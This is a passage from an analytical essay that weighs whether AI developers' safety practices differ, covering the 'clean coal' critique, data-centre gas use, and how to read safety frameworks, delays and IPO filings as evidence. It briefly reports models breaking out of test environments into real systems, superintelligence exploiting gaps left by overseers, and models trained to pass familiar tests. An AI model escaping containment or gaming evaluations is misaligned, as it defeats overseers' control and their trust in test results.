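He told the Wall Street Journal that he had moved to Anthropic because of its reputation for safety and had found its efforts sincere. But he no longer believed any company could responsibly build AI that outperforms people at a wide range of tasks unless governments stepped in or the whole industry slowed down. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead, but was afraid that it would, because "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." His testimony therefore supports the claim that no company's safety efforts are enough on their own much more strongly than the claim that companies' practices are converging, which for him was still a prediction.

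Coxon had worked at Anthropic for only four months, so he may not have seen much of how it made decisions. He left two months before his shares would have vested, which suggests he meant what he said. He still owned shares in OpenAI, but he criticised that company too, and more harshly in some respects.

The most important reply came from Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science research at Anthropic. He wrote that Coxon was right and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at over 10%. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he also said Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one. Hubinger had no obvious reason to say this about his own employer unless he believed it. He kept his job, however, so he and Coxon could agree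 about the danger but disagree about whether working at the more careful company was a reasonable response.

The Free Press Journal's *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'* reports that Coxon thought incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face had made American companies more likely to agree to slow down. He thought that preventing a global race might require a bigger sacrifice, such as a temporary ban on making models more capable.

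### Whether a little more care helps

Whether the ranking matters depends on how risk falls as care increases. Imagine a scale of care from 0 to 100, with a poor developer at 30 and a better one at 50. Suppose the risk of catastrophe stays at 30% until a developer reaches 80, then drops to 2%. The two developers are equally dangerous, and the better one's higher score should reassure nobody. But if the risk falls steadily from 30% at 0 to zero at 100, it is 21% for the poor developer and 15% for the better one. If the catastrophe would kill everyone, that difference of six percentage points amounts to nearly 500 million expected deaths, although the better developer would still be far too dangerous.

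Loss of control over superintelligence is the most plausible case in which safety practices must pass a threshold to help much. A system much cleverer than its overseers might find any gap they left, so closing half of the gaps would achieve little.

Gradual improvements to a safeguard can make little difference against a determined opponent until it blocks nearly every attempt. If a filter blocks 80% of requests for help with a pathogen, someone who can make 50 independent attempts is almost certain to get through. At 90%, they still succeed more than 99% of the time. Their chance falls to about 40% if the filter blocks 99% of requests, and to about 5% if it blocks 99.9%. Going from 80% to 90% therefore does almost nothing to stop them, although it halves the success rate of people who try only once. It would also help against the persistent user if the developer banned them after three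 attempts.

A critic may also believe in a threshold without knowing where it is. If it is equally likely to be anywhere on the scale, moving from 30 to 50 raises a developer's chance of having passed it by 20 percentage points. With the same risks as before, 30% below the threshold and 2% above it, the better developer's expected risk is about 5.6 points lower, almost the same as if risk fell steadily. So a critic who says the ranking hardly matters has to be confident that every developer is well below the threshold. Hubinger's remarks support that for superintelligence, but not for fraud or for the models people use today.

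Being closer to safe is valuable to a developer that will actually stop building, even if it makes no difference while the developer continues. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, there is no risk while safety research keeps up with capabilities, but the risk may jump as soon as capabilities get ahead. Suppose it jumps to a steady rate of 10% a year, however far ahead they get, and that one developer's capabilities are a year ahead of safety research and another's are five years ahead. The two developers are equally dangerous while they keep building. But if each paused until safety research caught up, the first would run a risk of about 10% in the meantime and the second about 39%.

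The more pessimistic supporters of the careful developer can accept nearly all of this. They see the insufficiency of safety practices as a reason to judge a developer mainly by whether it helps bring about binding limits on everyone, which Tegmark and Coxon also want.

If the insufficiency argument is right, a highly ranked developer should lose control of its models about as often as a poorly ranked one with equally capable models. In summer 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced about a week apart that their models had broken out of test environments and into real computer systems. These incidents fit the prediction, but both companies rank near the top, so a fair test would need an equally capable model from a developer near the bottom.

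## The "clean coal" critique

Tegmark and Coxon think that a somewhat more careful developer doesn't help enough, and other critics think it can make things worse. These critics say that Anthropic may well take better precautions than its rivals, but that those precautions make people comfortable with an industry they would otherwise resist, so the industry grows larger or lasts longer. Their favourite comparison for this entrenchment is "clean coal", the promise that power stations could keep burning coal without doing most of the damage.

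People who make this critique can accept that developers differ substantively, and even that Anthropic's models do less harm than anyone else's. They deny only that Anthropic's existence reduces total harm. Evidence that Anthropic tests its models more thoroughly than xAI may help their case, since better precautions are more reassuring.

### Where the comparison comes from

The comparison goes back at least to Karen Hao, a journalist who wrote *Empire of AI*, a book about OpenAI. In Science Friday's *How Is AI Being Used In The Iran War?*, a radio segment broadcast on 12 March 2026, she called Anthropic "the clean coal of AI" and added that clean coal doesn't exist. Alix credited her with the phrase "clean coal AI" in *The enemy of my enemy is…also my enemy?*, a May 2026 issue of the newsletter Computer Says Maybe.

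She was talking about Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. Many people had praised Amodei for refusing to let the American military use the current Claude in fully autonomous weapons, which choose a target and fire without a person. Hao replied that Amodei had no objection to such weapons in principle and had offered to help develop them with later models. He also accepted that Claude could analyse intelligence and suggest targets for people to approve, and newspapers had reported that the military was using it this way in Iran. Khlaaf, of the AI Now Institute, had told Hao that human approval is a poor safeguard because people tend to trust a machine's recommendations.

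The effect of Amodei's restriction depends on how often officers disagree with the model. If Claude suggests 50 wrong targets and officers catch 40 of them, keeping a person involved does a lot of good, but if they catch only five, the result is close to what he refused to allow.

Hao's objection to Anthropic goes beyond this dispute. She told Kelly Kimball that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all develop AI by "scale at all costs". They train ever larger models on ever more data, which takes land, electricity, fresh water and many workers to sort the data and moderate the models' output. In an interview with Drilled, a climate publication, she cited a McKinsey estimate that the industry's growth could add two to six times California's energy use to the world's grids within five years. She said the companies justify this damage with benefits that may never arrive, and that the people who breathe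 the fumes don't get to decide how long to wait for those benefits.

Hao would prefer small systems built for particular tasks, such as forecasting the weather or fitting more renewable power onto the grid. These systems need little energy and use carefully chosen data. She also told Drilled that AI companies defend themselves as oil companies do, by calling their product inevitable and its harms necessary for progress. The usual argument for a careful developer assumes that powerful AI is coming anyway. Hao rejects that assumption, and she objects to giant models even when they are well tested.

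Hao goes too far when she says that companies have no scientific basis for scaling. The scaling laws are a good reason to expect larger models to be more capable, though they don't show whether such models are worth building. Small systems can't do much of what people use large ones for, such as writing software on request. Hao can reasonably think that society should give this up, but someone could accept the science and still disagree, because that is a judgement about whether the benefits outweigh the drawbacks.

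Hao's remark on the radio was mainly that Anthropic isn't what it claims to be. Alix turned it into an argument about consequences, saying that "clean coal AI" is a more palatable story about the same expansion. People who believe the story either quietly support the expansion or get used to it, and both responses delay what Alix calls a serious reckoning. This argument needs different evidence from Hao's charge, because a company could be completely sincere and still have this effect.

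### The version about superintelligence

The activist Holly Elmore makes a similar argument about a different harm in *Anthropic delenda est* ("Anthropic must be destroyed"). She campaigns for a pause in all frontier AI, and her main objection is to trying to build superintelligence without public consent or a scientific consensus that it is safe. She argues that Anthropic does this like the other developers, and does further harm by persuading people that superintelligence would be safe in the right hands. She says many people won't oppose an industry unless all of it is bad, so one respectable company shields the others from opposition.

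Elmore also gives a tactical reason to single out Anthropic. If campaigners brought down xAI, OpenAI and Google DeepMind but spared Anthropic, they would have won the race for it.

Scott Alexander considered this sort of campaign on his blog Astral Codex Ten in 2022. He imagined a "fossil fuel community" in which Exxon and Greenpeace staff went to the same parties, roughly as AI developers and safety researchers did. He asked whether the researchers should become as hostile to AI companies as environmentalists are to oil companies, and mostly concluded that they shouldn't. He argued that shaming AI companies would most harm those most responsive to it, and that developers who cared less would take the lead. Using made-up dates, he asked whether it would be better for OpenAI to build superintelligence in 2040 or for Facebook to build it in 2044. He conceded that a delay of thirty years rather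 than four might change the answer.

Elmore can reply that she wants to stop every developer, so the lead wouldn't pass to anyone. That works if her campaign succeeds, but if it damages Anthropic's reputation without winning a pause, it could have the effect Astral Codex Ten warned of.

### The version about gas

Some criticism of Anthropic is about actual fossil fuels. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic skips six-year waitlist with massive $3.4 billion gas turbine generator deal* reports that the company agreed in September 2026 to take over orders for gas-fired generators with a capacity of 1.7 gigawatts. The Financial Times had reported the deal, but Reuters could not immediately verify it and Anthropic didn't respond to Reuters' questions, according to CNA's *Anthropic secures $3.4 billion generator deal for AI data centers, FT reports*. Grist, an environmental news site, describes the purchase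 as the largest known single one of its kind by an AI developer. Charlie Cray of Greenpeace told Grist that a company with Anthropic's reputation for responsibility should show the world how to do better.

Anthropic had already agreed to use Colossus 1, xAI's data centre in Memphis, which runs on gas turbines. According to Willison (2025), xAI installed turbines there without equipment that would have cut their nitrogen oxides from 9 parts per million to 2, and planned to use that equipment only once it had its air permits. In *Why Anthropic’s ultra-dirty deal shouldn’t surprise you at all*, the climate writer Ketan Joshi (2026) calculated that a new solar plant beside Colossus 1 would produce about 0.05 terawatt-hours a year. The data centre uses about 2.9, so the plant would reduce the gas burned by less than 2%.

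Other developers have made similar arrangements:

- xAI accounts for most of the two gigawatts of on-site power now running at American data centres, according to Khaleej Times' *AI's hunger for power sparks US private gas plant boom* (2026).
- The company building OpenAI's first Stargate data centre, in Texas, has bought 29 gas turbines that could together produce 986 megawatts, Tom's Hardware reports.
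- Meta says it has cut its emissions by 23.8 million tonnes since 2021. Digi.no's *KI-giganter bygger egne gasskraftverk*, a Norwegian summary of an investigation by Wired, reports that three gas projects in Ohio could wipe out more than a tenth of that, even at half capacity.
- Google's parent company, Alphabet, bought the energy developer Intersect in late 2025, according to LB.ua's *FT* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the Financial Times report.

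Wired also found that the permits for eleven data centre campuses linked to OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and xAI would allow more than 129 million tonnes of greenhouse gases a year. The companies expect to emit less, because the permit limits are based on the plants running at full power. But the energy researcher Jon Koomey said data centres run more steadily than ordinary power stations, so their emissions may come close to the limits.

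Anthropic doesn't look cleaner than these rivals, and it publishes less. Grist cites an analysis by the firm Integrum ESG of 15 companies in the AI supply chain, in which all but Anthropic and SpaceX, which owns xAI, reported their direct emissions and those from the energy they buy. The New Republic's *Does Generative AI “Work”?* adds that Anthropic urged the American government to set a target for building gas plants. In its favour, Anthropic has promised to cover any rise in electricity prices that its data centres cause, to use cooling that needs less water, and to support carbon removal, though none of these promises requires it to burn less gas.

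A customer who cares mainly about the climate therefore has little reason to prefer one of them over another. The newsletter Climate Insiders decided against switching from Claude to Google's Gemini because it had seen no evidence that Gemini was meaningfully cleaner.

This makes the clean coal comparison a poor fit for the literal version, and Grist doesn't make it. Clean coal at least involved modifying a power station. Anthropic's reputation comes from its work on AI safety, and people may extend it to emissions, where the company has done little to earn it. That is a good reason to demand emissions figures from Anthropic, but the entrenchment argument requires a real improvement that reassures people, and there is hardly any on emissions.

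### What happened to clean coal

"Clean coal" has always been both a set of technologies and a slogan. Global Energy Monitor's *Clean Coal* covers the industry's marketing campaign and subsidies as well as the engineering. In the 1980s the phrase mainly meant removing the pollutants that cause acid rain. By the 2000s it meant carbon capture, in which a plant separates carbon dioxide from its exhaust and stores it underground.

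Two American projects were supposed to prove that carbon capture could work at coal plants. One was a plant in Kemper County that Mississippi Power began building in 2010. The company planned to turn local coal into gas, remove about 65% of the carbon dioxide and burn the remaining gas, for a little under $3 billion. By 2017 the cost had passed $7 billion, and the equipment that turned coal into gas still didn't run reliably. The company gave up on coal and burned natural gas instead, so Kemper never captured carbon commercially.

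Petra Nova, near Houston, did better. It cost about $1 billion, opened in 2017, and treated part of the exhaust from one unit of a large coal plant. Its owners aimed to capture 1.4 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year and averaged about five-sixths of that over three years. They made their money by pumping the gas into an old oil field to force out more oil. When the oil price collapsed in 2020, they shut the equipment down until 2023.

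Even at its target, Petra Nova would have captured about one ten-thousandth of the carbon dioxide from the world's coal. Nijhuis (2014), in *Can Coal Ever Be Clean?*, put global coal burning at eight billion tons a year. Project Drawdown's *Clean coal isn’t all it’s cracked up to be* counts only two coal plants worldwide that capture carbon, and says the process can use up to a quarter of a plant's energy. Carbon capture also doesn't reduce the pollution coal causes before it reaches the plant.

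It is harder to say whether the promise prolonged the use of coal, because nobody can observe what would have happened without it. In the United States, coal's share of electricity fell from about half in the mid-2000s to less than a fifth two decades later, mostly because gas, wind and solar power became cheap. If the slogan was meant to save the industry there, it failed. But it may have slowed the decline by giving politicians a reason to approve new plants and put off limits on carbon.

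The oil industry's climate promises are a little more informative. The New Republic's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Wants Us to Think He’s Building a God* (2026) recalls that several large producers declared their support for a global climate agreement before the 2015 Paris talks, and that by 2021 a few European companies had fairly plausible plans to shrink their oil and gas business. They seem to have acted partly because they feared governments would force them to. Governments never did, and the companies abandoned most of the plans. They had also kept lobbying against rules they disliked. The promises lasted about as long as the threat of regulation, which suggests they were at least partly a substitute for regulation.

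A reassuring phrase can evidently stay in use after the safeguards that once gave it some meaning are removed. Gizmodo reports that President Trump praises "beautiful, clean coal" while his administration exempts almost 70 power plants from limits on mercury and soot due to take effect in 2027.

### The argument in premises

The critique becomes easier to test when its steps are separate:

1. The activity is harmful at its core.
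2. The careful company's measures deal with only part of the harm.
3. The measures make the activity more acceptable, so people do more of it or go on doing it for longer.
4. The additional activity does more harm than the measures prevent.

The premise about core harm is easy to accept for coal, because burning carbon makes carbon dioxide, but computing doesn't involve a reaction like that. Joshi himself says that nothing about a building full of computers has to pollute the air, and he blames companies for choosing to build so large and so fast. According to *Bypassing the Grid*, by the research firm Cleanview, companies are in a hurry because a grid connection can take seven years and a large AI data centre can earn $10 billion or more per gigawatt, so they buy whatever generators they can get. About three-quarters of the on-site generating equipment that Cleanview could identify runs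 on gas.

For superintelligence, the premise holds only if nobody can make such a system safe. If the problem is hard but solvable, careful development is more like building aircraft that don't crash. Elmore can object to the gamble without knowing which is right, but she can say that a careful developer does the same core harm as a careless one only if the problem can't be solved.

The New Republic points out that the world doesn't depend on large language models as it does on fossil fuels. A sudden end to coal, oil and gas would be disastrous, so partial measures can be the best option available while countries build alternatives. Nearly everyone remembers life before chatbots, so a critic of AI can demand a halt without asking people to give up electricity, and has less reason to accept a cleaner version as a stopgap. This argument will weaken as more businesses come to depend on AI.

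Almost all safety measures, including seat belts, are partial, so the critique holds only if these measures miss most of what matters. Its supporters disagree about what that is. Khlaaf is concerned about the harm AI does now, while Elmore thinks Anthropic is failing to prevent a future catastrophe. A filter on questions about pathogens directly addresses one serious danger but does nothing about an AI system smarter than its overseers.

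### Whether a careful company makes AI more acceptable

This premise separates the critique from ordinary complaints about hypocrisy. Joshi describes the best example. In early 2026, a campaign called QuitGPT urged people to stop using ChatGPT because OpenAI was willing to work with the military, and it openly encouraged them to pay for Claude instead. People who were angry enough to quit ChatGPT ended up subscribing to another chatbot. Alix mentions that two large philanthropic organisations, Ford and the Omidyar Network, hold stakes in Anthropic. On the Media's *How Anthropic Became Holier Than Thou* reports technology journalist Brian Merchant's view that the company's ethical image seems to be contributing to its enormous valuation.

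All of this is better evidence that the image helps Anthropic than that it helps the industry. If a million people leave ChatGPT for Claude and ask the same questions, Anthropic has grown but people use AI no more than before. If Claude is the safer product, total harm has fallen. The campaign increased harm only if enough of those people would otherwise have given up chatbots, and nobody seems to have counted how many would have.

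Investment is a more likely way for Anthropic to enlarge the industry, because investors who trust it can pay for computing power that might not otherwise exist. Zvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* describes an exchange in which the policy advocate Nathan Calvin made a list that included $500 billion of deals for computing power, and Amodei replied with a list of sacrifices Anthropic had made for safety. The two lists don't contradict each other, and critics think the conduct Amodei listed helps attract the money for such deals.

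But developers can expand without a good reputation. xAI built the industry's best-known gas-powered data centres despite a lawsuit by the NAACP, an American civil rights group, and years of protest in Memphis. Anthropic's image has not reassured the public much about AI either. Hao told Science Friday that 80% of Americans now want some regulation of the industry, and that local campaigns against data centres have become an effective movement.

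Anthropic may even make AI less acceptable. Coal companies didn't warn that coal might kill everyone, whereas The New Republic counts Amodei and Altman among the loudest voices warning about their own products. The magazine suspects that the warnings also make the two men look like the only people who understand AI well enough to regulate it. But voters who hear that a product could end humanity might just as easily support a ban. The warnings' effect on public opinion matters more to Elmore's version of the critique than anything Anthropic does with its filters.

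### How much extra activity cancels the gain

The last premise is about quantities. The numbers here are invented, because nobody has measured the real ones. Suppose AI does 100 units of harm a year. A careful developer accounts for 30% of the activity and cuts the harm from each unit of its own activity by 40%. Total harm falls by 0.3 × 0.4 = 12%, to 88 units. If reassurance then increases everyone's activity by a proportion g, the improvement disappears when

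88 × (1 + g) = 100, which gives g ≈ 14%

In general, if the measures reduce total harm by a fraction f, the break-even growth is f/(1 − f).

The result changes a good deal if rivals copy some of the improvement. Suppose they cut their own harm per unit by 20%, half as much as the careful developer does. Total harm falls by 12% + 0.7 × 20% = 26%, and activity has to grow by about 35% to cancel that. It also matters whose activity grows, since an extra unit does less harm at the careful developer than at its rivals:

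| | Rivals copy nothing | Rivals copy half |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in total harm before any growth | 12% | 26% |
| Growth that cancels it, if everyone grows equally | 14% | 35% |
| Growth that cancels it, if only rivals grow | 12% | 33% |
| Growth that cancels it, if only the careful developer grows | 20% | 43% |

The same calculation applies to how long an industry operates. If it would have lasted ten years at a constant size, and the improvement cuts its yearly harm by 12%, operating for an extra 16 months cancels the gain.

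Only growth caused by reassurance should count, and that is the hardest part of the critique to test. Digi.no reports that gas capacity planned specifically for American data centres rose from four gigawatts at the start of 2024 to nearly 100 two years later. The industry is growing so fast for other reasons that nobody could pick out an additional 14% due to one company's reputation, so neither critics nor supporters can show whether the break-even point has been passed.

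The economist William Jevons noticed in the nineteenth century that more efficient steam engines led people to burn more coal, and Willison mentions the same effect in connection with AI's energy use. The effect doesn't carry over directly to safety measures, because it depends on efficient engines making coal power cheaper. Testing, filters and delayed releases tend to make AI more expensive or slower to arrive, which should reduce its use somewhat. For the critique to hold, any extra use that comes from reassuring people has to outweigh this reduction too.

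The 40% figure is plausible for emissions. *Off-grid data centers have 60-80% higher emissions* (Hausfather, 2026) recommends connecting data centres to the grid instead of building private gas plants. If off-grid centres emit 60–80% more, a developer that used the grid would emit roughly 40% less for the same computing. That reduction would be a substantive improvement, and Anthropic's generators move the company further from it.

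For superintelligence, the critique depends on whether a careful developer makes governments less likely to stop the race in time, rather than on total activity, because a single catastrophe could be final. Suppose that without such a developer, governments have a 30% chance of stopping the race, which would remove the danger, and that the chance of catastrophe is 20% if they don't. The overall risk is then 0.7 × 20% = 14%. If the careful developer lowers the 20% to 16%, it reduces the overall risk unless its reassuring presence cuts the chance of a halt to below 12.5%. But if its safety work only lowers the 20% to 19%, cutting the chance of a halt to 26% is enough to raise the overall risk slightly above 14%.

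Elmore's argument is therefore strongest if Anthropic's methods would do little to control superintelligence. Hubinger's admission that the company has no plan for aligning superintelligence supports her case. Her argument would fail if Anthropic's warnings made a halt more likely.

### Low-tar cigarettes and sulphur scrubbers

Two older products show how differently a partial fix can turn out. From the 1960s, tobacco companies sold "light" cigarettes that delivered less tar when a machine smoked them. Many had tiny holes in the filter that mixed air with the smoke. To get their usual dose of nicotine, smokers inhaled more deeply, covered the holes with their fingers or smoked more. In 2001 a review by the US National Cancer Institute found no meaningful benefit to public health, and concluded that many smokers had switched to light cigarettes instead of quitting.

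In the break-even formula, f was close to zero because the improvement occurred only in the machine, so almost any reassurance did net harm. For AI, the danger is that a developer's models could behave well in tests but no better than a rival's when people use them, which would reassure people without any safety benefit.

Sulphur dioxide from coal plants causes acid rain and contributes to the fine particles that damage lungs. A scrubber sprays the exhaust with a mixture, usually containing limestone, that reacts with the sulphur dioxide and removes 90% or more of it. With f at 0.9, coal burning would have to rise tenfold to cancel the gain. American power stations cut their sulphur dioxide emissions by more than nine-tenths between 1990 and 2020, although much of the drop came from cheaper low-sulphur coal and the move to gas. Gizmodo cites research that attributes 460,000 American deaths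 between 1999 and 2020 to pollution from coal plants. The great majority occurred before 2008, when fewer plants had scrubbers.

From 1995, US law also helped by limiting the total sulphur dioxide that power stations could emit, while letting them trade permits within the limit. Suppose the limit is 9 million tons and scrubbers make coal so respectable that utilities want to burn 14% more of it. They have to clean the extra exhaust or buy permits from someone who has cut emissions, so the total stays at 9 million tons. A binding limit therefore prevents reassurance from increasing the harm the limit covers. Frontier developers have no equivalent limit, so a careful one has to rely on the public not drawing the wrong conclusion from its precautions.

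Scrubbers did not reduce carbon dioxide emissions, however, and a utility that had spent hundreds of millions of dollars on one had good reason to keep its coal plant open long enough to recover the money. Scrubbers saved many lives by cutting sulphur pollution, but they may also have prolonged carbon emissions. Similarly, a safety measure that makes chatbots much less useful to criminals could help to keep the race to superintelligence going.

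## How to tell a difference in practice from a difference in presentation

Someone who admires Anthropic, someone who thinks competition makes every developer alike, and someone who calls the company "clean coal" could all read the same safety framework as confirming their view. But they expect different things to happen, and outsiders can check some of their predictions.

| | A careful developer reduces total harm | Competition makes developers alike | Every developer falls short | A careful developer entrenches the industry |
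|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pledges under pressure | It keeps its pledges after rivals drop theirs | Developers near the front weaken the same expensive pledges | Pledges are too weak to prevent catastrophe even if developers keep them | Pledges last about as long as the threat of regulation |
| Costly choices | It gives up time or money with a rival close behind | Developers show restraint only with a large lead or a paying customer | Some make sacrifices, but none gives up its place at the frontier | Sacrifices happen, and they attract customers and investors |
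| Independent tests | Its models do better than equally capable ones | Equally capable models do about equally well | Models may differ on everyday misuse, but no developer can reliably control the most capable ones | Its models may well do better |
| Effects on rivals | Rivals copy the practices that reduce harm | Rivals copy what is cheap and visible, and cut testing when they fall behind | Copying leaves everyone short of what is needed | Rivals share in the respectability, and binding laws come later |

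The view that competition makes developers alike conflicts most clearly with the view that some are more careful when a precaution would sacrifice revenue or a lead over rivals. If a developer holds back a finished model while a rival is only weeks behind, that is hard to reconcile with the first view. The second is hard to defend if every leading developer drops the same expensive precaution within a few months.

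Independent tests are also relevant to that dispute, as long as the models are about equally capable. They do little to settle the argument about entrenchment, which depends on how rivals and governments respond.

### How far an observation should move a belief

An observation is useful if it is much more likely on one view than on another. The likelihood ratio measures this. Here it is the probability of seeing something if a developer is careful, divided by the probability of seeing it if the developer is careless. By Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a belief on new evidence,

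odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

Suppose someone thinks a developer is equally likely to be careful or careless, which is odds of 1 to 1. The developer then publishes a safety framework. If 95% of careful developers and 80% of careless ones would publish one, the likelihood ratio is 95/80, or about 1.19. The odds become 1.19 to 1, and the probability that the developer is careful rises from 50% to 54%.

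Suppose the developer instead delays its flagship model by six weeks to improve its safeguards. If 30% of careful developers would do this at some point and 5% of careless ones would, the ratio is 6, and the probability rises to 86%. Most careful developers in this example would never delay a model this way, but a delay is still strong evidence because far fewer careless ones would.

These percentages are invented, and the result depends heavily on the 5%. If 15% of careless developers would delay, the ratio falls to 2 and the probability to 67%. People who argue about whether a delay was impressive usually disagree, without saying so, about what share of careless developers would also have delayed.

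On the same figures, 5% of careful developers and 20% of careless ones have no framework. Lacking one therefore lowers the probability that a developer is careful to 20%, which makes a missing framework much stronger evidence than a published one. Never having delayed a model lowers the probability only to 42%, so delays are informative mainly when they happen.

Many weak pieces of evidence can add up to strong evidence if they are independent. Ten independent observations as weak as the framework would have a combined ratio of about 5.6, nearly as high as the delay's. But a framework, a system card, a safety blog and a speech by the chief executive aren't independent, because a careless company with a good communications department would produce all of them. The tenth document therefore adds very little to the first.

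The method also exposes a weakness in many criticisms of Anthropic. A long list of one company's broken promises is evidence that it breaks promises, but only weak evidence that it is worse than its rivals unless someone has searched the rivals' records just as hard. Anthropic gets more of this scrutiny than most companies.

### Costly signals

In 1973, the economist Michael Spence used education to explain why some actions are more convincing than others. An employer can't see how productive an applicant will be, but the applicant has a fairly good idea. According to Macmillan's *Signaling to Solve Asymmetric Information Problems*, the receiver can learn from a signal only if the net benefit of sending it differs between types of sender.

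Suppose a degree raises someone's total earnings by $40,000. Getting it costs an able student $30,000 in fees and effort, and a less able one $50,000 because the work is harder. Only the able student enrols, so an employer can treat the degree as evidence of ability even if the course taught nothing useful. If the degree cost them $10,000 and $20,000 instead, both would enrol and the employer couldn't use it to tell them apart. Even an expensive signal is useful only if it costs the people who would otherwise fake it more than they would gain.

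A delay costs a careful AI developer about as much in lost sales as a careless one, but the careful developer also values the harm the delay prevents. If a six-week delay costs $300 million in sales and earns $200 million worth of goodwill, a careless developer expects to lose $100 million and releases on time. A careful developer that values the prevented harm at $150 million comes out $50 million ahead by its own accounting, so it delays.

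If delays impress customers and journalists so much that the goodwill is worth $350 million, the careless developer will delay too, and nobody will be able to tell the companies apart. The public may still benefit if the careless developer uses the time to test its model. But it delayed to earn goodwill, so it will stop delaying when that no longer works.

A delay is also weaker evidence of care if the company was already behind schedule. Suppose that half of all developers, careful or not, are running late when a flagship is due, and that every late developer says it is taking extra time for safety. The others delay at the same rates as before. A delay now comes from 65% of careful developers (half of them, plus 30% of the remaining half) and 52.5% of careless ones. The likelihood ratio drops from 6 to 1.24, and the probability that the developer is careful is 55%, hardly higher than after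 reading a framework. Even if only one developer in ten runs late, the probability falls from 86% to 72%.

It therefore matters whether the model was finished, whether a rival was about to release one, and whether the safeguards changed during the delay. The company knows all of this and has an obvious reason to attribute the delay to caution. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, a paper on international politics, starts from the general problem that people can't credibly reveal private information when others can see that they have a reason to lie.

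CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applied the paper's four mechanisms to AI. A company can tie its hands with a public commitment that would be embarrassing to break. It can sink costs, such as by building expensive test facilities. It can accept instalment costs, which it keeps paying over time, such as the cost of verifying its systems. Or it can take on reducible costs, which it pays at the start but may recover, such as investment in models that are easier to interpret.

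Some costly signs of a commitment to safety are more convincing than others. A promise meant to bind a company is convincing only if it stays binding, and four of the leading developers have already loosened their pledges to stop development. A test facility shows that a company once had money to spend on safety, but it may go unused when a release is urgent. Instalment costs, which a company pays over time, seem best for judging it over several years, because it has to keep choosing to pay them as its competitive position changes.

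The meaning of a signal also depends on how everyone else uses it. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) focuses on this, using ideas from evolutionary game theory. When Anthropic published the first responsible scaling policy in 2023, hardly anyone expected a developer to have one. If 40% of careful developers and 10% of careless ones would have published a framework then, the ratio was 4, compared with 1.19 now. If a race to the top spreads a practice, that practice becomes less useful for telling companies apart.

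In Spence's theory, the information a signal conveys may be worth less to society than it costs to disclose, as Autor points out in *Education, Human Capital, and Labor Market Signaling*, a lecture note for MIT students. The same can be true of safety documents. In April 2026 Anthropic published a 244-page system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had decided not to release to the public, as University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* recounts. Withholding the model is much more informative than the length of the card, which a rival could easily match. But a rival might also have withheld such a model for commercial reasons.

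### The evidence, from easiest to hardest to fake

From the easiest to fake to the hardest, the main kinds of evidence are roughly:

1. statements by executives and staff
2. published policies
3. the share of money, staff and computing power that goes to safety
4. statements that carry legal liability
5. independent tests
6. audits with internal access
7. decisions against the developer's own interest

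Statements about safety are common and easy to make, but they are stronger evidence when they go against the speaker's interests. Hubinger's admission that his employer has no plan for aligning superintelligence is far better evidence than any number of speeches about responsibility.

Five of the nine developers in the *AI Safety Index* have published a safety framework. A policy is harder to fake when it is specific enough for outsiders to catch the company breaking it. Almost any conduct is consistent with "we will test for dangerous capabilities," but a company that commits to finishing six specified tests before any employee uses the model would break that commitment if it gave employees access after only five.

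Resource shares ought to be more revealing, since computing power spent on safety isn't available for products. But developers rarely publish them, and the figures are easy to inflate. Much of the work that stops a model from insulting customers also makes it sell better, and a company can count all of it as safety. The shares also depend on the total used to calculate them. OpenAI promised in 2023 to devote a fifth of its computing power to controlling superintelligence, but this meant a fifth of what it had secured by then, which its later purchases would far exceed. Similarly, a hundred safety researchers would be nearly 2% of Anthropic's staff, which Zvi puts at about 5,300, but a tiny fraction of Google's. Google DeepMind's staff alone would be a fairer comparison, but it doesn't publish the number.

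#### Share-offering filings

Anthropic's prospectus is the best current example of a statement with legal liability. The company first sold shares to the public in November 2026. Anthropic (2026) announced that it was pricing 980 million shares at $83 each, and that the American securities regulator had declared its registration statement effective the same day. Buyers can sue if the registration statement contains an important falsehood or omission. About $81 billion was at stake, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic began trading after biggest IPO*, so the company's lawyers will have read every sentence with the risk of a lawsuit in mind.

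Liability of this kind discourages companies from lying but gives them little reason to hold back warnings. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* cites Jay Ritter, a specialist in share offerings, who says that companies going public commonly list a wide range of risks. A careless developer with competent lawyers would probably also warn that its models could be catastrophic, so the warning has a likelihood ratio close to 1.

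By contrast, a company that promises investors it will delay any model it can't control, and then doesn't, gives them grounds to sue. Lawyers tend to remove such promises, so their absence proves little, but one that stays in deserves some weight. Zvi complained that Anthropic plays down its willingness to make sacrifices, and the legal risk partly excuses this.

The most useful passages in Anthropic's S-1 are admissions about how the company works now. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that its models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly carry out its research, including safety research, and that misaligned models could undermine that work. *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, from NDTV Profit, reports that Anthropic also concedes that it regularly makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough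 to release, and that its safeguards against misuse could be out of date or switched off by accident. A competitor could quote any of these admissions to a nervous customer. But outsiders can't yet compare them with an equivalent document from OpenAI, which doesn't plan to go public until 2027. Google and Meta have filed investor reports for years, but AI safety is a much smaller part of what their investors need to know.

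Securities filings exist to protect shareholders, which limits what they cover. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the filing contains little about the risks to everyone else and proposes a second prospectus for the public. Even an honest filing might omit harms to the public that don't affect the share price.

#### Tests, audits and sacrifices

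Independent tests don't rely on a developer to measure its own model. Government institutes, universities and non-profit groups now test many of the leading models, sometimes before release. A developer can still influence the result by deciding when testers get the model, for how long, and whether they get the version without safeguards. It can also train a model to do well on a familiar test.

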